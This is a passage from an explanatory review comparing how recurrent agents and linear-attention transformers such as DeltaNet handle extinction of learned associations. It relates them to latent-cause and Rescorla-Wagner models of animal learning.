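Both agents respond to the failures without any change to their weights. The first averages the failures with its earlier successes, like a latent-cause learner that assigns everything to one cause, while the second soon attributes them to a new situation.

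### Detecting a change and remembering what came before

The resemblance to latent-cause inference goes beyond the speed of extinction. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the agent's problem as inferring a hidden task variable that stays fixed while the state of the environment changes. The agent's recurrent activity can represent which task is likely, much as a posterior does, and its weights store what it learned about such tasks.

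A latent-cause learner also keeps the value it learned in the old situation. Genewein and colleagues' networks had no incentive to keep old values, because the probability in each new segment was drawn independently of earlier segments. In people, Pisupati and colleagues distinguish learners who assume that one situation has changed, and discard their old estimate, from learners who assume that several situations can recur, and keep an estimate for each.

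When the payoff returns, an agent trained on situations that recur should relapse more readily than one trained on situations that never return. Suppose two agents have seen 20 failures in the present situation and both expect a change on 5% of visits. The first has learned that changes lead to a new, unknown payoff rate, and the second that they lead back to the old rate of 90%. After a single reward, the first expects a payoff rate of 30% and the second 50%.

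Recordings from networks give some support to the idea that they make inferences through their activity. In *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025), 40 recurrent networks chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%. These probabilities swapped once partway through the task. The networks had a pattern of activity that tracked the probability of a swap, rising after a missed reward and falling after a reward. Disturbing this activity biased the networks' choices, so the activity helped produce them. The same pattern appeared in monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

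However, Kim and colleagues had trained the networks to imitate a Bayesian model's choices, so the experiment does not show that reward alone leads a network to infer changes. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* is better evidence on this point. Its networks learned from reward to approximate Bayesian inference efficiently, including context-dependent resets. But the task was to decide from perceptual evidence whether to act or wait, and it did not involve losing a payoff.

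The design of an agent's memory can also rule out this kind of inference. When the hidden task never changes, the order of past experiences carries no information about it. *MATE* (2026) therefore proposes an agent whose memory ignores order. Such a memory would represent 20 rewards followed by 20 failures the same way as the same 40 outcomes in random order. Unless its observations included the time, the agent could not tell a payoff that had ended from one that had always been unreliable. The 2010 latent-cause model has the same limitation when it assigns all trials to one cause.

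### Extinction inside a transformer

Transformers use an operation called attention to retrieve relevant information from earlier in their input. In some variants, known as linear attention, the model compresses that input into a table of associations and updates the table as it reads. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that one of these variants, DeltaNet, updates its table by the Rescorla-Wagner rule:

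S ← S + αkᵀ(v − kS)

Here S is the table, k is a list of numbers that represents the cue, v represents the outcome, and kS is the outcome the table predicts. These changes happen while the model reads, with its trained weights fixed.

Qiao first applied the update rules directly to a cue that was paired with an outcome and then presented alone. DeltaNet's rule removed 97% of the response. The simplest form of linear attention removed none, because it only adds associations and a missing outcome adds nothing. A third variant, in which all associations fade, removed 18% whether or not the cue was presented.

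Standard transformers use softmax attention, which has no exact counterpart among the learning rules. In Qiao's test, the response of softmax attention fell by half because it averaged equal numbers of trials with and without the outcome. If all the trials look alike, the response would fall to a third of its original level after 20 trials with the outcome and 40 without. This averaging treats all the trials as coming from a single cause and doesn't store the old value separately.

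Qiao then looked for spontaneous recovery in 60 small trained models by presenting unrelated items after extinction. One version of DeltaNet seemed to recover 8.11% of the original response. But the models were biased towards the recent outcome whatever the cue, and some tests fell outside the range of positions used in training. When Qiao used a new cue as a control and kept the tests within that range, the apparent recovery dropped to 0.29%, and no setting showed a larger average rise. DeltaNet's rule also showed no savings in relearning, because extinction had erased the association.

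An agent with fixed weights can therefore still lose an old value during extinction. The weights determine how it learns from its input, and it can unlearn an association as it processes that input without changing them. Qiao's models had only one or two layers and were trained on artificial associations, and the tests did not include a return to an earlier context. Larger language models may learn to keep separate associations for different contexts, as the maze agents did with replay.
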